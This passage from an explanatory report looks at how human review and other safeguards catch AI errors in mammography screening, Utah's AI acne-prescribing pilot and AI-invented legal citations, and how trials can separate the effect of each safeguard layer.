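| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 100% | 56% |

The 44% reduction in workload comes from an interim analysis published in 2023, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

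Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They matter because a service that finds more cancers at screening might be finding mostly harmless ones. HealthDay (2026) reports that the rate with AI was "noninferior", meaning that the trial ruled out an increase larger than the researchers had decided to tolerate. About 82 women had interval cancers with AI, compared with 93 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

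AI-supported screening found about 80% of the cancers diagnosed by the end of that period, compared with 74% for two radiologists, a statistically significant difference according to epocrates. But it found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening and prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have shown up within two years. Some would probably have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm.

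The MASAI trial shows that software can direct radiologists' time without an obvious loss of safety. It does not show that one radiologist is as good as two, because the single radiologist also had the software's score and marks. The trial did not test education for the women being screened, who can also help catch cancers that screening missed. A woman who knows that a mammogram can miss cancer has a better reason to see a doctor if she finds a lump before her next screening.

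### Loosening review in stages in Utah

In MASAI, at least one person read every case. Utah's pilot with the company Nolla Health, which began on 5 October 2026, is designed to phase out review of every case. Patients photograph their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The AI then chooses from eight acne creams and gels and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must review each prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. The AI then prescribes by itself for another 400 patients, and a physician reviews all of those prescriptions afterwards, once a week. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, says the sample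 in this last stage is checked weekly, which would reveal problems sooner.

The pilot also has safeguards that do not depend on these reviews. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes severe acne, oral medicines, and patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. Nolla must report any harm to the state within 24 hours. Patients have weekly check-ins and can reach a clinician at any time, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness, and peeling, so most errors should do little harm.

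The first two stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If each patient gets one prescription and the physician recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one error is:

| True error rate | In the first 100 prescriptions | In the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

If the physician recognises only half the errors, the last figure falls from 39% to 22%. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 500 without an error it could be as high as 0.6%. To show with the same confidence that serious errors happen less than once in 1,000 prescriptions, physicians would need to review about 3,000 and find none. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough to reveal rare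 errors if the cases resembled real patients and someone knew the right answers.

Suppose that in the final stage the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 100. If one prescription a month contains a serious error, the sample has a 10% chance of including it. Samples are better at detecting a general decline in accuracy. Suppose the company investigates whenever a month's sample contains three or more errors. If a software update raised the error rate from 1% to 3%, each month would have a 58% chance of triggering an investigation. Before the update, about one month in 12 would have produced a false alarm.

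A bigger sample would not help with information the physician never receives. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, a physician who reviews the same photographs and answers will probably miss it too. A question at the weekly check-in might catch it. Teaching patients why the question matters would also help, because only they know the answer.

Nolla must also report how often the physicians agree with the AI. That figure could be misleadingly high if they see the AI's choice first. Having some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would be a better test.

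HealthDay describes a Utah pilot whose stages depend on the number of patients, whereas two other Utah pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is better if the approval depends on results, because a pilot may reach its 500th patient before anyone has seen a rare error.

Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. This could make the clinician a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failures of a system they have little control over. However, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it to use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

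### Invented citations in court filings

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The software developer Simon Willison expected the publicity to teach other lawyers to be careful, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). The researcher Damien Charlotin records the case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of court decisions about AI-invented material, and had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026).

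The warnings, rules and training meant to keep invented cases out of legal briefs all work by persuading the lawyer to make the same check. Chatbots tell users to check important information, professional rules make lawyers responsible for what they file, and law schools teach students to read the cases they cite. An invented case is far easier to catch than a plausible wrong dose, since anyone with access to a legal database can look it up. But if the lawyer skips the check, all three safeguards fail together, so they count as one layer when estimating the combined risk of failure.

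More AI review does not necessarily add another safeguard. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer in a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable*, who put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. He filed two more documents with false citations after the court had begun asking about the first.

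The judge in *Flycatcher* blamed the lawyer for refusing to verify AI output, not for using AI. She ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in legal fees and costs, and entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case without a trial. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, by contrast, the tribunal held the airline responsible because a customer had no reason to doubt its chatbot. Courts expect a lawyer to know that AI output needs checking. But the client in *Flycatcher*, an indirect user of the AI, suffered the heavier penalty even though only the lawyer could reasonably have checked the output.

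Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. They had the chatbot's warning but no legal training, and often couldn't afford to ask a lawyer. They therefore lacked some of the layers of protection that failed together in the lawyers' cases.

The database cannot show how often these safeguards fail, because nobody knows how many people used AI and checked its work. It also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and many that an opponent or colleague caught before a court wrote about them.

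The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible because AI use seems to be rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges might also have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem.

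The 117 cases recorded for the fourth quarter by 23 November don't reliably show the trend, because Charlotin often finds cases late. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October (Vaquill AI, 2026), but the later figures imply that at least 2,217 cases date from before October.

Judges are supposed to catch lawyers' errors, but they too have relied on false AI output. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal court in Mississippi issued an order, drafted by a law clerk using AI, that contained a nonexistent case, made-up passages of legislation and statements from fictitious people. In October 2026, an appeals court cancelled a later order in the case and assigned the case to another judge.

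An independent safeguard would look up each citation even if the lawyer forgot to. Hicks's organisation, Free Law Project, offers free tools that check AI's work against real court records, and a court could run a similar check on every filing. Legal research tools that search real documents still produced false material 17–33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. A look-up can prove that a case exists, but a person still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. Hicks notes that AI also makes legal arguments that subtly hurt the client, which no citation checker would catch.

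### Which layer did the work

Charlotin credits better technology for the fall in cases, but fines, publicity and new court rules were also encouraging lawyers to check. Controlled trials often can't separate the effects of different measures either, because they compare a whole package with ordinary practice. MASAI tested the choice of one or two readers together with the marks on the images. Penda's first study compared clinicians who had alerts and coaching with clinicians who had neither.

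A factorial trial can separate two layers by testing every combination of them. Suppose researchers assigned alerts and coaching separately and counted treatment errors per 100 visits:

| | No coaching | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 50 | 49 |
| Alerts | 47 | 41 |

In this invented example, alerts alone prevent three errors, coaching alone prevents one, and the two together prevent nine. The combination prevents five more errors than the separate effects add up to, because coached clinicians act on the alerts. No single way to divide the credit for those five is correct. A manager who added alerts first would credit alerts with preventing three errors and coaching with six, while one who added coaching first would credit coaching with one and alerts with eight.

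A factorial trial needs about four times as many participants to measure the extra benefit of combining two interventions as to measure an average effect of the same size. Dividing the women in the MASAI trial into four groups would have left only about 45 interval cancers in each, too few to detect a modest difference. At Penda, coaches work with whole clinics, so researchers would have to assign coaching by clinic, with only 16 clinics to divide among the groups.

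A deployer that has already decided to use alerts could give them to everyone and introduce coaching in randomly chosen clinics first. This would show whether coaching is worth paying for in addition to the alerts, though not what coaching does without them.

Researchers also need to know which errors each layer misses. Shadow mode helps because it records what a layer would have done even when another layer has already acted. But the errors that are caught are a poor guide to those that are missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrong answers, suppose that the reviewer, as part of a test, also sees those the filter stopped. The filter catches 900, the reviewer catches 800, and 780 are caught by both. A standard estimate of the total, assuming that the two catch errors independently, is 900 × 800 ÷ 780, or about 923. Together they caught 920, so researchers would conclude that about three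 errors were missed, when the true number was 80. To find out what both layers miss, researchers would have to plant plausible wrong answers to questions whose correct answers they already knew, or check a random sample of accepted answers against information that neither the filter nor the reviewer had.
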